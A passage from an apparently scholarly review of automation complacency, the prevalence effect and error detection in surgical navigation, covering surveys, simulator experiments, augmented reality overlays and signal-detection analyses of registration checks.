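The attentional account suggests that practice with a reliable aid mostly strengthens the habit of not checking, because the aid almost always works. Practice with deliberate failures may do better. Telling people to be careful neither removes the competing work nor specifies when to look. The participants in the 1992 report knew that the computer was not completely reliable and that they had to catch whatever it missed, but those in the constant condition still missed most of its failures.

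### Why rare errors are harder to find

People also miss more errors because errors are rare, even when they are looking for them. Researchers call this the prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked people to look for a tool among other objects on a cluttered background, a task similar to screening airport baggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when one image in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

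People miss rare failures for at least two reasons. When they rarely find anything, they stop searching sooner. They also demand stronger evidence before they report a target, so they raise fewer false alarms and miss more real targets. In surgery, when guidance rarely fails, surgeons are less likely to reject correct guidance and more likely to miss an error.

Haste may partly explain why people miss more targets when targets are rare. In *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, Fleck and Mitroff (2007) let people correct their previous answer, and most of the extra misses disappeared. Participants had evidently seen many of the rare targets just after pressing the wrong key. Haste is a less likely explanation for the cancers that breast radiologists missed in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013). The researchers added 50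 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a single session, where half the cases had cancer, they missed 12%. That session differed from clinical work in other ways, and the study covers only one hospital, so rarity may not account for the whole difference.

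Asking for more evidence when errors are rare is often sensible. Signal detection theory, the standard mathematics of such decisions, shows how much more. Let p be the share of guidance that is wrong. To keep the expected cost as low as possible, a surgeon should reject the guidance if what they see is more likely under wrong guidance than under correct guidance by at least this factor:

(1 − p)/p × (cost of a false rejection / cost of a miss)

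Suppose 2% of registrations are wrong, as in the invented example of 1,000 registrations. If a miss and a false rejection were equally harmful, the surgeon should repeat the scan only when the evidence favours an error by at least 49 to 1. If a miss is 100 times as harmful, that threshold falls to 0.49 to 1, so the surgeon should repeat the scan even when the evidence slightly favours a correct registration. A surgeon who accounts for how rare errors are, but not for how much harm they do, will accept far too many doubtful registrations.

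Applying the prevalence effect to guidance takes some extrapolation. People in these experiments searched a crowded image for an object, while a surgeon compares a pointer with one known landmark, so giving up the search early may matter less. The tendency to demand stronger evidence should carry over, because the surgeon also has to decide whether a small gap comes from a real error or an unsteady hand.

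### Does more automation make failures worse?

Automating one task often helps people with the others. In another experiment in the 1992 report, the computer took over one of the three cockpit tasks completely for ten minutes at a time. People tracked the target more accurately when the computer handled the gauges or the fuel, and they reacted faster to the gauges when it handled the tracking or the fuel. The benefit shrank with practice. But people noticed only some of the small irregularities in the automated task. When asked afterwards, they reported 50% of them when the computer did the tracking, 40% when it monitored the gauges and 25% when it managed the fuel.

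Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014) looked for the same pattern across 18 experiments in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*. They compared degrees of automation, which are higher when a machine takes over later functions, such as choosing an action, or does more within each function. With a higher degree of automation, people performed better while it worked and their workload tended to fall, but they had less situation awareness and performed worse when it failed. The harm was most likely where automation went from analysing information to selecting actions.

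Navigated control and robotic arms cross that boundary, but a navigation pointer does not. The meta-analysis therefore gives some reason to expect more trouble from a failed robotic plan than from a failed pointer display. It does not show how much more, because it summarised only the direction and statistical significance of the effects. Most of the evidence comes from laboratory simulations, which leave out much of what helps a surgeon recover from a failure, such as the feel of the bone and the rest of the team.

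In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) challenged the finding. They studied licensed operators in a full-scale nuclear power plant simulator and did not find the expected trade-off. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020) replied that the study had not properly tested what happens when automation fails. A null result from one simulator can't overturn 18 experiments, but this one came from trained crews doing realistic work, which is closer to surgery than most of the evidence for the trade-off.

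### When is it right to check less?

The research so far treats a missed failure as a sign that someone checked too little. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki disputed that inference in 2000. Checking takes attention, and an aid that is nearly always right warrants little of it. Even a perfect checking strategy will miss some failures, because a person can look at only one thing at a time. In the cockpit simulation, each undetected fault lasted ten seconds. Someone who looked at the gauges every 20 seconds would miss half the faults, and whether 20 seconds is too long depends on what the other tasks require. "To claim that behaviour is complacent is to blame the operator", Moray and Inagaki write, in a passage quoted in *Complacency*, an article on accident investigation by the consultancy Aerossurance.

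Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, object to the concept itself. They argue that saying a pilot missed a warning because of complacency replaces one label with another and doesn't explain how the miss happened. If the only evidence of complacency is the missed warning, no observation could show that the explanation is wrong. The NASA definition is open to this criticism because it attributes the lapse to self-satisfaction, which nobody measured.

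The founding experiment is also open to the first objection. The researchers told participants to focus on tracking and fuel because the gauges would be automated. People who neglected the gauges were, to some extent, following instructions, and the faults they missed did no damage. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, by Bagheri and Jamieson, works out the best strategy for such a task by assigning a penalty to each way of dividing attention. They applied the model to data from earlier experiments. In the model, the best strategy did not depend on how reliable the automation was. People with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than they could have, but they became more efficient over time, whereas growing complacency should have made them less efficient.

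In the study by Parasuraman and colleagues, the variable group caught far more failures than the constant group, yet it did not do significantly worse at tracking or fuel management. If the extra monitoring did not impair those tasks, the constant group could have caught more failures without doing worse at them, and efficient use of attention can't fully justify its misses. But the groups were small, and the measures may have been too coarse to detect a small decline.

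Both objections are much weaker if researchers say in advance how often a person ought to check, and then record how often they do. Complacency is then a measurable shortfall in checking, which can occur even when nothing goes wrong. Merritt and colleagues note that some researchers already define it this way, partly to avoid the circularity of inferring complacency from an error. However, the right rate of checking is difficult to determine.

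A simple calculation for spinal screws shows what that rate depends on. Suppose that someone may knock the reference frame in the pause after any screw, with probability p. A check costs c, and a screw placed on wrong guidance does harm H, both expressed in minutes of operating time so that they can be compared. If the surgeon checks before every k-th screw, a knock spoils (k − 1)/2 screws on average before the next check. The expected cost per screw is therefore

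c/k + p × H × (k − 1)/2

and it is lowest when k is close to √(2c/(pH)).

With a one-minute check, a knock after one screw in 1,000 and harm worth 500 minutes, checking before every screw costs 1 minute per screw. Checking before every second screw costs 0.75 minutes, and before every eighth about 1.9 minutes. The best interval changes with the frequency of knocks and with the harm:

| Chance of a knock per screw | Harm worth 500 minutes | Harm worth 5,000 minutes |
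|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | Check before every 2nd screw | Check before every screw |
| 1 in 10,000 | Check before every 6th screw | Check before every 2nd screw |

A surgeon who checks before every sixth screw is therefore checking at the best interval in one cell of the table and far too seldom in another. The best interval grows with the square root of the average time between knocks, so if knocks become 100 times rarer, it grows only tenfold. People who reduce their checks in proportion to the failures they see will check too little, even if they judge the aid's reliability correctly.

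The calculation assumes a check that catches every knock and never rejects good guidance. If 5% of checks led to a needless 12-minute repeat scan, the average check would take 1.6 minutes instead of 1, and the best interval in the first cell would lengthen from two screws to three. Surgeons therefore have good reason to use a check less often if it produces many false rejections.

Nobody knows how often surgical navigation is wrong, because neither clinical series nor adverse-event reports measure this. An outsider therefore can't call a surgeon complacent for skipping a single check. Never rechecking is much harder to defend where a misplaced screw could injure the spinal cord. If that harm is counted as equivalent to 5,000 minutes of lost time, a check before about every sixth screw would be justified even if a knock disturbed the guidance only once in 100,000 screws.

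### What complacency questionnaires measure

If some people are more prone to complacency than others, a hospital might hope to identify them with a questionnaire. The best known is the Complacency Potential Rating Scale, which Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman developed with 139 students and published in 1993. Respondents rate how much they agree with statements, for example that a cash machine saves time compared with a bank teller, or that automatic landing systems have made flying safer. Merritt and colleagues point out that these statements are mainly about trust in particular machines. Someone can correctly believe that automatic landing is safe and still watch the instruments closely.

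The scale does predict some behaviour. Gawron describes a study by Prinzel and colleagues (2001) in which 40 students did the same three kinds of cockpit task. Those who scored above the median on the scale were worse at monitoring the automated system and at tracking, which they did by hand. The tracking result fits poorly with the attentional account, because people who neglect an automated task in favour of manual work should do the manual work at least as well as others. Scores on the scale also correlated strongly with questionnaires about everyday absent-mindedness (0.71) and proneness to boredom (0.60), so high scorers may have been less attentive in general.

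Merritt and colleagues wrote ten new statements about using and monitoring automation under a heavy workload, and tested them on 475 people online. The statements fell into two groups, one about using automation to lighten the load and one about the need to monitor it. Only answers to the monitoring group were significantly related to how often people said they would check an automated system in imaginary situations. The correlation had a magnitude of 0.42, so those answers accounted for about 18% of the variation. The study didn't observe actual monitoring, and people who say they would check in answer to one question are likely to say so in answer to the next. The researchers suggest eye tracking as a stronger test. Until a questionnaire passes such a test with surgeons, hospitals have little basis for using one to decide who can be trusted to supervise a robot.

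## Do surgeons who use navigation check less and notice less?

Most research on complacency has studied people at flight simulators. There is much less evidence on surgeons, and discussions of it often conflate three effects. Surgeons may check the aid less, they may see less of the operative field because following the display takes attention away from the patient, and they may lose the skill of working without the aid or never acquire it. Any of these can happen without the others. For example, a surgeon who tests the registration before every screw can still overlook an injured vessel beside the drill, and one who could no longer operate without navigation may still check it diligently.

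### How often surgeons say they check

The main evidence on checking is a German survey that Bahner-Heyne and colleagues published in 2009. They sent five questionnaires to each of 292 hospitals and asked the heads of surgery to pass them to surgeons with experience of navigation. They received replies from 213 ear, nose and throat, neurosurgery, orthopaedic and trauma surgeons at 94 hospitals. Each surgeon rated a series of statements on a five-point scale, based on their last five operations with navigation.

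On average, the surgeons considered their systems reliable and trusted them. Most said they usually tested the system again during longer operations (81.4%) and before particularly critical steps (96.8%). But 42 surgeons (19.6%) reported no checks after the initial calibration in longer operations, and seven (3.2%) reported none even before a critical step. Fifteen (7%) said they would follow the system if it contradicted their own judgement. The surgeons were also very confident they would notice a malfunction quickly, and only ten (4.7%) doubted it.

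The 19.6% figure is the share of surgeons who said they don't usually check repeatedly during a long operation, not the share who never recheck. It would include a surgeon who checks once, at the riskiest moment. At least 35 of these 42 surgeons must have said that they check before critical steps, because only seven people in the whole sample said they don't. Most of the 42 may therefore be saving their checks for the steps where an error would do the most harm, which can be a reasonable policy. Failing to check even before those steps, as seven surgeons reported, is much harder to defend.

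Following the system against one's own judgement isn't always a mistake either. Suppose the guidance is wrong in 2% of cases and a surgeon's unaided estimate of the position is wrong in 10%, independently of each other. Only the surgeon is wrong in 9.8% of cases, and only the system is wrong in 1.8%, so when exactly one is right, it is the system 84% of the time. A surgeon who always preferred their own estimate would reject a lot of correct guidance. When the two disagree, the better response is to test the registration before drilling further.

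The answers can't show whether surgeons would notice a wrong registration, because surgeons only know about the malfunctions they noticed. A surgeon might have worked through ten malfunctions, of which four were obvious and six left the screen looking normal and did no visible harm. If she caught the four quickly and never learned of the other six, she would sincerely but wrongly believe she had caught every one.

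The question about conflicts has a similar weakness. It assumes that the surgeon has already formed a judgement that contradicts the screen, but a complacent surgeon hasn't looked for the evidence needed to form one. People also tend to describe what they think they ought to do, especially when a question concerns patient safety. Bahner-Heyne and colleagues themselves treat the answers only as a first screening for possible problems.

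The sample may also be more favourable to navigation than surgeons in general. The published response rate of 38.4% is for hospitals, and 18 of the 112 that replied said only that they did not use navigation. Of the 1,460 questionnaires sent out, 213 (about 15%) came back. The heads of surgery chose who received one, and enthusiasts may have been more willing to answer. The survey also covered only systems that display a position, so it contains no evidence about surgeons who supervise a robotic arm.

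Counting checks in the operating room would avoid the problem of memory. Roethe, Rösler and colleagues (2021) counted pointer-based navigation checks in a randomised trial at the Charité hospital in Berlin, reported in *Augmented reality visualization in brain lesions*. Surgeons removed 55 brain lesions, 39 with a microscope that adds navigation information to the view and 16 with conventional navigation. To measure complacency, an observer would also have to record why the surgeon picked up the pointer, because touching a known landmark tests the registration, while using the pointer to find where an unfamiliar spot lies on the scan relies on it.

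Eye tracking could add information about checks that involve only a glance, and surgeons can wear the equipment while they work. In *Measuring Situation Awareness of Surgeons in Laparoscopic Training*, Tien, Atkins and colleagues (2010) used a head-mounted tracker to compare four experts with four novices, who removed a gall bladder from a dummy while a second monitor displayed simulated vital signs. The task involved no navigation, and there appears to be no published eye-tracking study of whether surgeons check navigated or robotic guidance.

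There also appears to be no experiment in which practising surgeons, working as they normally would, met a navigation error they hadn't been told to expect. Researchers have asked people to judge whether an alignment is right, but the participants knew to look for an error, so we still don't know how often surgeons miss one because they didn't check. The survey makes some complacency plausible, particularly in the small group that never rechecks, but it can't establish how common complacency is.

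### Operating with a drill that stops itself

Psychologists in Berlin and surgeons in Leipzig have tested more directly what surgeons notice about the patient's anatomy while an aid is working. They ran a series of experiments on navigated control, which stops a powered instrument at the border of a planned safe zone. They chose mastoidectomy, an operation in which the surgeon drills infected bone out from behind the ear. The surgeon has to remove as much of it as possible without injuring the facial nerve, the dura (the membrane around the brain) or the sigmoid sinus (a large vein).

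*Automation in Surgery: The Impact of Navigated-Control Assistance* (Luz, Mueller and colleagues, 2010) describes the first experiment, in which 14 advanced medical students and new graduates who had never performed a mastoidectomy operated on an artificial skull. The skull had replaceable, 3D-printed bone and sensors that recorded injuries to most of the delicate structures. After two practice operations without support, each participant operated once with navigated control and once without it, and half of them started with navigated control. The vein lay further forward in the test bones than in the practice bones, which made an injury more likely.

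During the operation, participants had to press a pedal whenever they heard a tone. Slower reactions would suggest they had less attention to spare. Partway through, the researchers interrupted them and asked them to estimate the drill's distance from six structures and the time remaining, list the steps they had completed, and answer three questions about the patient's anatomy.

| | Without support | With navigated control |
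|---|---|---|
| Operations with an injury | 3 of 14 | 0 of 14 |
| Average duration | 64 minutes | 100 minutes |
| Workload, as participants rated it (0 to 20) | 9.3 | 13.5 |
| Frustration, as participants rated it (0 to 20) | 6.4 | 15.0 |
| Average reaction time to the tone | 1,039 ms | 1,151 ms |
| Correct answers about the anatomy, out of 3 | 1.64 | 1.0 |
| Correlation between estimated and true distances | 0.47 | 0.51 |

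All three injuries were to the sigmoid sinus and would have had severe consequences in a real patient. The difference is expected from a system that cuts the power before the drill reaches the vein, but three injuries are weak evidence on their own. If the support had no effect, all three would still occur in the same condition one time in four. The workload results are mixed. Participants rated the operation as harder with support and reacted more slowly to the tone, but their heart rates rose less. The work was more annoying with support, but it may have been less frightening because participants knew the drill would stop.

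Participants with support recalled the anatomy less well, but they may have paid just as much attention to the patient and had a smaller exposed area to look at. Almost all of the difference comes from two of the three questions. Without support, 12 participants described the position of the vein correctly, compared with six with support. For the dura, the numbers were five and one. Luz and colleagues explain that the system stopped the drill before participants could reach either structure, so they had no opportunity to see where it was.

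The statistical evidence for the difference is also borderline. Luz and colleagues called the difference only marginally significant in 2010. They reported it as significant in a later, fuller report of the same experiment because they used a one-sided test, which counts only a difference in the expected direction. The other three measures of awareness (distances, completed steps and remaining time) did not differ significantly between the conditions, but with 14 participants the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

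The missing knowledge could matter even if the participants were fully attentive. A surgeon who has relied on the drill to stop in time has less evidence for questioning a planned border than one who has uncovered the vein and can see that the border runs through it. The experiment compared supported with unsupported drilling but didn't test this, because someone had outlined the safe zone correctly beforehand, so participants had no error in it to detect.

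### What false stops did

The system did fail in one visible way. It stopped the drill at the border, as intended, but also when the camera lost sight of the markers, for example because something blocked its view. Participants were looking through a microscope and had to look up at the navigation display to learn why the drill had stopped. The researchers saw many false stops and suspected that they caused most of the frustration. The interruptions also explain much of the extra time and may explain the slower reactions to the tone.

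False stops may also have affected how much bone participants removed. In a 2012 German conference paper, *Einfluss einer Navigated Control-Unterstützung auf die Qualität des Operationsergebnisses*, Luz, Manzey and colleagues used a laser to measure the cavities that the same 14 people had drilled. They compared each cavity with the one that an experienced surgeon had picked as the best without knowing how it had been drilled. Participants removed an average of 1,793 mm³ too much bone without support and 464 mm³ too much with it. But with support they also left more infected bone behind, 688 mm³ compared with 449 mm³, which would increase the risk of a new infection.

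The researchers had not expected this second difference, because the system does not prevent a surgeon from removing all the bone inside the safe zone. They suspect that participants sometimes mistook a false stop for the border and gave up on that area too early. If so, this is automation bias, because the participants relied on the stop when they could have seen from the bone and the display that they had not reached the border. But nobody asked them why they had stopped drilling, so this explanation is still a guess.

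Luz and colleagues conclude that the benefit outweighs the drawback, because support reduced the excess drilling by 1,329 mm³ and increased the leftover bone by only 239 mm³. Those volumes aren't really comparable, because a few cubic millimetres next to the facial nerve can matter more than hundreds elsewhere, and a single unopened pocket of infection may be enough to bring the patient back. The comparison also slightly favours navigated control, since the reference cavity was one of the 14 that participants drilled with support.

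Complete beginners may also gain more from a protective stop than surgeons would. When the same group tested seven experienced surgeons on the simulated operation, navigated control again improved the quality of the result and reduced physiological effort, but the surgeons took longer and felt they were working harder. Experienced surgeons therefore still had these drawbacks, although seven people are too few to compare precisely with the novices.

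In a further experiment, 18 surgeons performed the operation with navigated control, with no navigation, and with distance control, a less automated system that gives surgeons information but leaves the decisions to them. Distance control had the same benefits for safety and physiological effort as navigated control, but it added less time and subjective workload and reduced situation awareness less. This fits the pattern that Onnasch and colleagues found across 18 experiments. In their literature review, *Impact of image-guided surgery on surgeons' performance*, Luz, Strauss and Manzey (2016) also distinguish systems that only inform the surgeon from those that intervene directly in the surgeon's decisions and actions. They credit systems that only inform with improving orientation as well as safety.

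It is less clear how much of the problem comes from automation itself and how much from a camera that kept losing its view. A system with better tracking would make fewer unnecessary stops, and surgeons might work faster and feel less frustrated. But they would also have fewer reasons to look up at the display and check what the system was doing. Better tracking could therefore both reduce workload and increase complacency, and none of these experiments separates these effects.

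### Unexpected findings in plain view

An aid can also draw attention away from the patient without blocking the surgeon's access. Augmented reality guidance draws the outlines of planned targets or hidden anatomy onto the surgeon's view, so the surgeon doesn't have to look back and forth between the patient and a separate screen. In *Surgeons blinded by enhanced navigation*, Dixon, Daly and colleagues (2013) tested whether people who use this guidance still notice things they aren't looking for.

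Thirty-two surgeons and trainees used an endoscope, a thin camera, to guide an instrument to a target in a cadaver. The researchers randomly assigned 15 of them to see anatomical outlines drawn over the camera picture and the other 17 to see the picture alone. The researchers had also placed a critical complication and a loose screw in clear view near the target, without telling the participants.

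| | Outlines over the picture (15 people) | Plain picture (17 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Noticed the complication | 0 | 7 |
| Noticed the screw | 1 | 7 |
| Noticed at least one of them | 1 | 12 |
| Median distance from the target | 2.10 mm | 4.13 mm |

The group with the outlines got about twice as close to the target, but only one of its members noticed anything unusual. Even in a small experiment, differences this large would be hard to explain by chance. Ten of the 17 people who used the plain view also missed the complication.

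Dixon and colleagues attribute the misses to inattentional blindness, the failure to notice a visible but unexpected object while concentrating on something else. In the best-known demonstration, people count how often a team passes a ball in a video, and about half fail to see a person in a gorilla suit walk through the scene. This differs from complacency, because participants in Dixon's experiment could miss the complication even if the outlines were perfectly accurate, and checking the registration more often would not have helped them see it.

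Hults, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Inattentional blindness in medicine*, urge caution about attributing misses to inattentional blindness. They found only 14 articles with experiments on it in medicine, and they conclude that most of the studies don't clearly separate it from other reasons for missing something. For a proper test, they say, the object must be entirely unexpected, people must be able to do their main task without detecting it, and the researchers must ask directly whether they saw it. Only the first unexpected object counts, because people who have noticed one odd thing will start looking for more.

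By that standard, an experiment with two planted findings gives a clean result only for the one each participant met first. Surgeons may also regard watching for complications as part of any operation, in which case the complication wasn't wholly unrelated to their task. The distinction makes no difference to the patient, as Hults and colleagues acknowledge, but it matters for prevention. Tests of attention and working memory predict how well people divide their attention between things they expect, but in a meta-analysis of 74 samples they hardly predicted who would notice something unexpected. If surgeons miss complications through true inattentional blindness, a hospital can't solve the problem by choosing surgeons who score well on attention tests.

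Experience may offer some protection against missing things, but the evidence on experts is mixed. In a simulated traffic stop that Hults and colleagues describe, 58% of police trainees failed to notice a gun on the dashboard, compared with 33% of experienced officers.

In a later randomised experiment, participants watched part of a video of a robotic kidney operation with a solid overlay, a wireframe overlay or none, and some of them had to count the instruments' movements. The extra mental load of counting significantly affected whether participants noticed two foreign bodies, but the type of overlay did not. This doesn't necessarily contradict Dixon's experiment, because following guidance may absorb more attention than seeing the lines on the screen. Dixon's participants followed the outlines to reach a target, whereas people watching a video had no use for the overlay because they weren't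 steering anything.

The systematic review *Utility of optical see-through head mounted displays in augmented reality-assisted surgery* describes another comparison that supports Dixon's result. In an on-screen simulation, researchers compared guidance drawn over the surgical view with guidance shown next to it. The overlay distracted people from important events in the real view, even when registration was perfect.

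A later trial by Dixon's group helps put the gain in accuracy in perspective, though it tested a different display and did not measure noticing. In *Three-dimensional virtual navigation versus conventional image guidance*, Dixon, Chan and colleagues asked 37 surgeons and trainees to find six landmarks in a cadaver's sinuses. Each person found three with a standard display of flat CT slices and three with a three-dimensional virtual view on a monitor beside the endoscope picture. The average error was 6.1 mm with the slices and 5.7 mm with the virtual view, a gain the researchers considered too small to matter, partly because some landmarks were areas and not exact points. The virtual view did not significantly change speed or workload.

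In the 2013 experiment, the outlines nearly halved the error, but the comparison group had only the plain endoscope picture. In the later trial, both displays included navigation, and the more lifelike view improved accuracy very little. Surgeons who already use ordinary navigation might therefore gain less accuracy from a compelling overlay than the 2013 result suggests. However, the later trial doesn't show how much an overlay would add, because the virtual view wasn't drawn over the endoscope picture. Dixon and colleagues say they did not study distraction, and they recommend doing so before such displays come into routine use.

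Supporters of augmented reality expect it to help attention, and some evidence supports this. *Integrating augmented reality virtual patients into healthcare training*, a review, summarises a 2017 comparison by Léger in which students, researchers, engineers and neurosurgery assistants outlined a simulated brain tumour. They finished sooner and shifted their attention less often with augmented reality than with traditional navigation. This is compatible with Dixon's finding, because an overlay keeps a surgeon's eyes on the operative field, but the surgeon may be looking at the outlines and not at the tissue behind them. An eye tracker would record the same direction of gaze whether the surgeon was looking at the outlines or the tissue, so researchers would also have to ask what the surgeon had seen.

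Clinical studies of these displays have mostly examined other outcomes. *The Role of Virtual and Augmented Reality in Transsphenoidal Surgical Approaches* (2026), a review of operations through the nose at the base of the skull, reports that the displays improve orientation and reduce the mental effort of switching between screens. It cites a series of 165 patients in which augmented reality improved orientation without disrupting the operation, and another of 15 patients in which an augmented system received an average efficacy score of 4.7 out of 5. Neither result shows whether surgeons still notice a complication beside the target, and in Dixon's experiment the group that navigated more accurately noticed less.

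### Losing a skill or never learning it

To notice that the screen is wrong, a surgeon needs an independent sense of where the instrument is. If long use of navigation weakens that sense, the surgeon may check as often as before and still accept bad guidance, because the landmark under the pointer no longer looks out of place. The surgeons in the German survey did not think navigation had harmed their own skills, but they expected it to hold back beginners who use it from the start of their training.

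The Berlin and Leipzig group tested that fear with 21 advanced medical students. All first performed the simulated mastoidectomy without support. Eleven then practised for five sessions with navigated control, and ten practised without it. After every session, they compared their work with a model result. At the end, everyone operated without support again.

Both groups improved. In the first test, three students injured a delicate structure (one from the manual group and two from the navigated-control group), but nobody did in the last. Across all 21 students, the average score on three anatomy questions rose from 1.1 to 2.0, and the average error in estimating the remaining time fell from 11.2 to 2.2 minutes. Neither improvement depended on how the students had practised. The researchers suggest that the automatic stop may have helped students learn, since it showed them where they had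 gone too far while they could still see the anatomy for themselves.

The result is reassuring, but a study of 21 students could easily miss a difference. The researchers argue that the effects of the training method were very small, so a larger sample would probably not have changed the conclusion. This holds for most of their measures but is less convincing for the expert ratings of surgical quality. For those ratings, differences in improvement between the groups accounted for about 14% of the variation not explained by other factors, which is a sizeable share but was not statistically significant.

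The students also had a direct view of the bone. In keyhole surgery, where orientation is harder, beginners may be more tempted to follow the screen and fail to develop their own sense of direction. The frequent false stops may also have protected learning, because the researchers warned the students about them in advance, which gave them a reason not to rely on the system completely.

The experiment covers the first few hours of learning, so it can't show what happens to surgeons who could once work unaided and then use navigation for ten years. To find out, researchers would have to test experienced surgeons without their usual system. The survey is a poor substitute because surgeons who always use navigation rarely have a chance to find out whether they have become worse without it.

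## How well can people spot a wrong alignment when asked to look for one?

People who check an alignment carefully will still miss an error that is too hard to see. To study the difficulty of seeing errors separately from complacency, researchers tell participants that some alignments are wrong and ask them to judge each one, with no other task.

Most of this research concerns 2D/3D registration, the alignment of X-rays with an earlier scan. In *Providing visual information to validate 2-D to 3-D registration* (2000), Guéziec, Wu and colleagues looked for ways to help clinicians check these alignments in robot-assisted hip replacement. More recently, a group at Johns Hopkins University has measured how well people check them.

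In the group's usual task, a participant sees an X-ray with an outline of the bone drawn over it. To make the outline, software positions the CT scan according to the registration, calculates the X-ray that this position would give, and traces the bone in that calculated image. If the registration is right, the outline follows the edges of the bone in the real X-ray. The participant accepts or rejects the alignment, as someone in the operating room would have to do just before drilling. The researchers know the bone's true position, so they can mark each answer right or wrong.

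### Displays that point to the error

In a related experiment with a headset, Gu, Martin-Gomez and colleagues (2022) asked 12 people to judge 36 alignments of a virtual shoulder socket with a physical model (*The impact of visualization paradigms on the detectability of spatial misalignment*). The participants were right 58% of the time, when chance would have given 50%. The researchers compared a wireframe, a silhouette and a heatmap that showed the remaining registration error in colour. People did significantly better than chance with the heatmap, but only one of the 12 liked it best, while six preferred the wireframe. A hospital that let surgeons choose their preferred display could therefore end up with a less effective one.

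In *Visualization in 2D/3D registration matters for assuring technology-assisted image-guided surgery* (2023), Cho, Grupp and colleagues tested three overlays on 12 pelvic X-rays with 22 participants. One showed only an outline. Another added circles around places where the outline might not match the bone, and the third added arrows from the outline to features in the X-ray that might fit it better. People did better than chance with all three. The circles and arrows both beat the plain outline, but which of the two did better depended on how the researchers set the limit for an acceptable error. With one fixed limit, the arrows gave the highest accuracy, 65.1%. With a separate limit for each display, the circles did best, at 70.4%.

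Where people look may explain some of these mistakes. Cho, Taylor and Unberath, in *Misjudging the Machine* (2024), tracked people's eyes while they judged alignments with the same three displays. They divided each image into square patches and gave more weight to patches where the calculated X-ray matched the real one poorly. People who looked at these patches more often, or for longer, made smaller errors. When the number of glances and the error were both scaled from 0 to 1, going from the fewest glances to the most was associated with an error about 0.22 lower. How widely people's gaze was spread over the image and how irregularly it moved between patches made no significant difference.

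The researchers hope that eye tracking could one day warn a team when a judgement is likely to be wrong, but the evidence is still thin. The eye tracker failed for 12 of the 22 participants, leaving ten. The two significant results had p-values of 0.016 and 0.022, and neither meets the threshold of 0.0125 that a strict correction for testing four measures would require. People may also look longer at a mismatch because they have already noticed it, in which case telling others to look longer would not help them find it. Glasses often caused the tracking to fail, which is a practical problem because surgical teams wear protective eyewear.

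### Does it help if the stakes feel real?

People sitting at a desk may not check as carefully as they would if a mistake could hurt a patient. *Feeling the Stakes* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 21 volunteers from a university. Everyone first practised on six X-rays in an office, then was randomly assigned to judge six more either there or in a mock operating room, with a draped dummy and a robotic arm that held a thin wire. The task simulated vertebroplasty, in which a surgeon pushes a needle into a damaged vertebra to inject bone cement. When participants in the mock operating room accepted an alignment, the arm moved as if to insert the needle, while those in the office only saw a message on the screen.

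The researchers excluded three people whose answers to a question about their surroundings didn't match the room they had been in, which left nine in each group.

| | Mock operating room | Office |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Sensitivity | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| Specificity | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| Average number of clicks | 11.0 | 5.5 |
| Felt they had to decide carefully (1 to 5) | 4.6 | 4.0 |
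| Felt their decisions had an impact (1 to 5) | 4.3 | 3.0 |
| Confidence in their answers (1 to 5) | 3.5 | 3.3 |

Participants clicked to lay the registration over the X-ray, so the group in the mock operating room probably compared the two images more often. They also felt that more was at stake, and their workload rose more between practice and test. But they were hardly more accurate. Cho and colleagues suspect that the task was too difficult for extra effort to help. If so, a surgeon who studies the same image for longer will gain little, because the image doesn't contain enough information.

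The experiment is too small to confirm this. Each person judged only six alignments in the test, so one answer changed their accuracy by 17 percentage points. The published averages and standard deviations give a 95% confidence interval for the difference in accuracy of about 14 points worse in the mock operating room to 20 points better.

### How far apart right and wrong alignments look

Accuracy depends both on how well people can tell wrong alignments from correct ones and on how readily they reject an alignment when in doubt. Signal detection theory separates the two. Suppose that each alignment gives the viewer an impression of how wrong it looks. Wrong alignments look worse on average, but the impressions vary and the two groups overlap. The discriminability index, d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations. If the impressions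 in both groups follow normal distributions with the same spread, then

d′ = z(sensitivity) + z(specificity)

where z(x) is the point on a standard normal distribution below which a share x of the values lies.

In the mock operating room, d′ was 0.52 + 0.74, or about 1.3. In the office it was 0.18 + 0.95, or about 1.1. A d′ of zero would mean that people were guessing. With a d′ of 1.3 and equal numbers of correct and wrong alignments, accuracy can't exceed about 74%, whatever threshold people use for rejecting an alignment. Someone who judged 95% of both kinds correctly would have a d′ of 3.3. The pointer check in the earlier invented example (75% sensitivity, 95% specificity) had a d′ of 2.3.

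These values are rough because they come from group averages. If people differ in how readily they reject an alignment, averaging their rates makes d′ look lower than it is for a typical person. Six answers per person are too few to calculate d′ individually, since anyone who caught every error would have an infinite value.

### A thousand alignments with twenty errors

Suppose people with these abilities check 1,000 alignments, 20 of which are wrong. How many they would catch depends on what "sensitivity" means, which *Feeling the Stakes* doesn't define. It could be the share of wrong alignments that people rejected, which is the natural reading for an error check. It could also be the share of correct alignments that people accepted, because the same group's study of AI assistance counts an acceptable alignment as a "positive". The two definitions give the same d′ but different counts.

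| | Wrong, caught | Wrong, missed | Correct, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity refers to wrong alignments: mock operating room | 14 | 6 | 225 |
| Sensitivity refers to wrong alignments: office | 11 | 9 | 167 |
| Sensitivity refers to correct alignments: mock operating room | 15 | 5 | 294 |
| Sensitivity refers to correct alignments: office | 17 | 3 | 421 |

Under either definition, most of the rejected alignments are correct. With the natural assumption, people in the mock operating room reject 239 alignments, and only one in 17 of those is wrong. A surgical team that had this experience would soon stop taking rejections seriously.

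Accuracy can also be misleading when errors are rare. The checkers in the first row judge 769 of the 1,000 alignments correctly, whereas someone who accepted every alignment without looking would judge 980 correctly but miss all 20 errors.

If people rejected more or less readily, the results would be as follows, under the natural assumption and with d′ unchanged at 1.26.

| How readily people reject | Wrong, caught | Wrong, missed | Correct, rejected |
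|---|---|---|---|
| Reluctantly, so that they reject only 5% of correct alignments | 7 | 13 | 49 |
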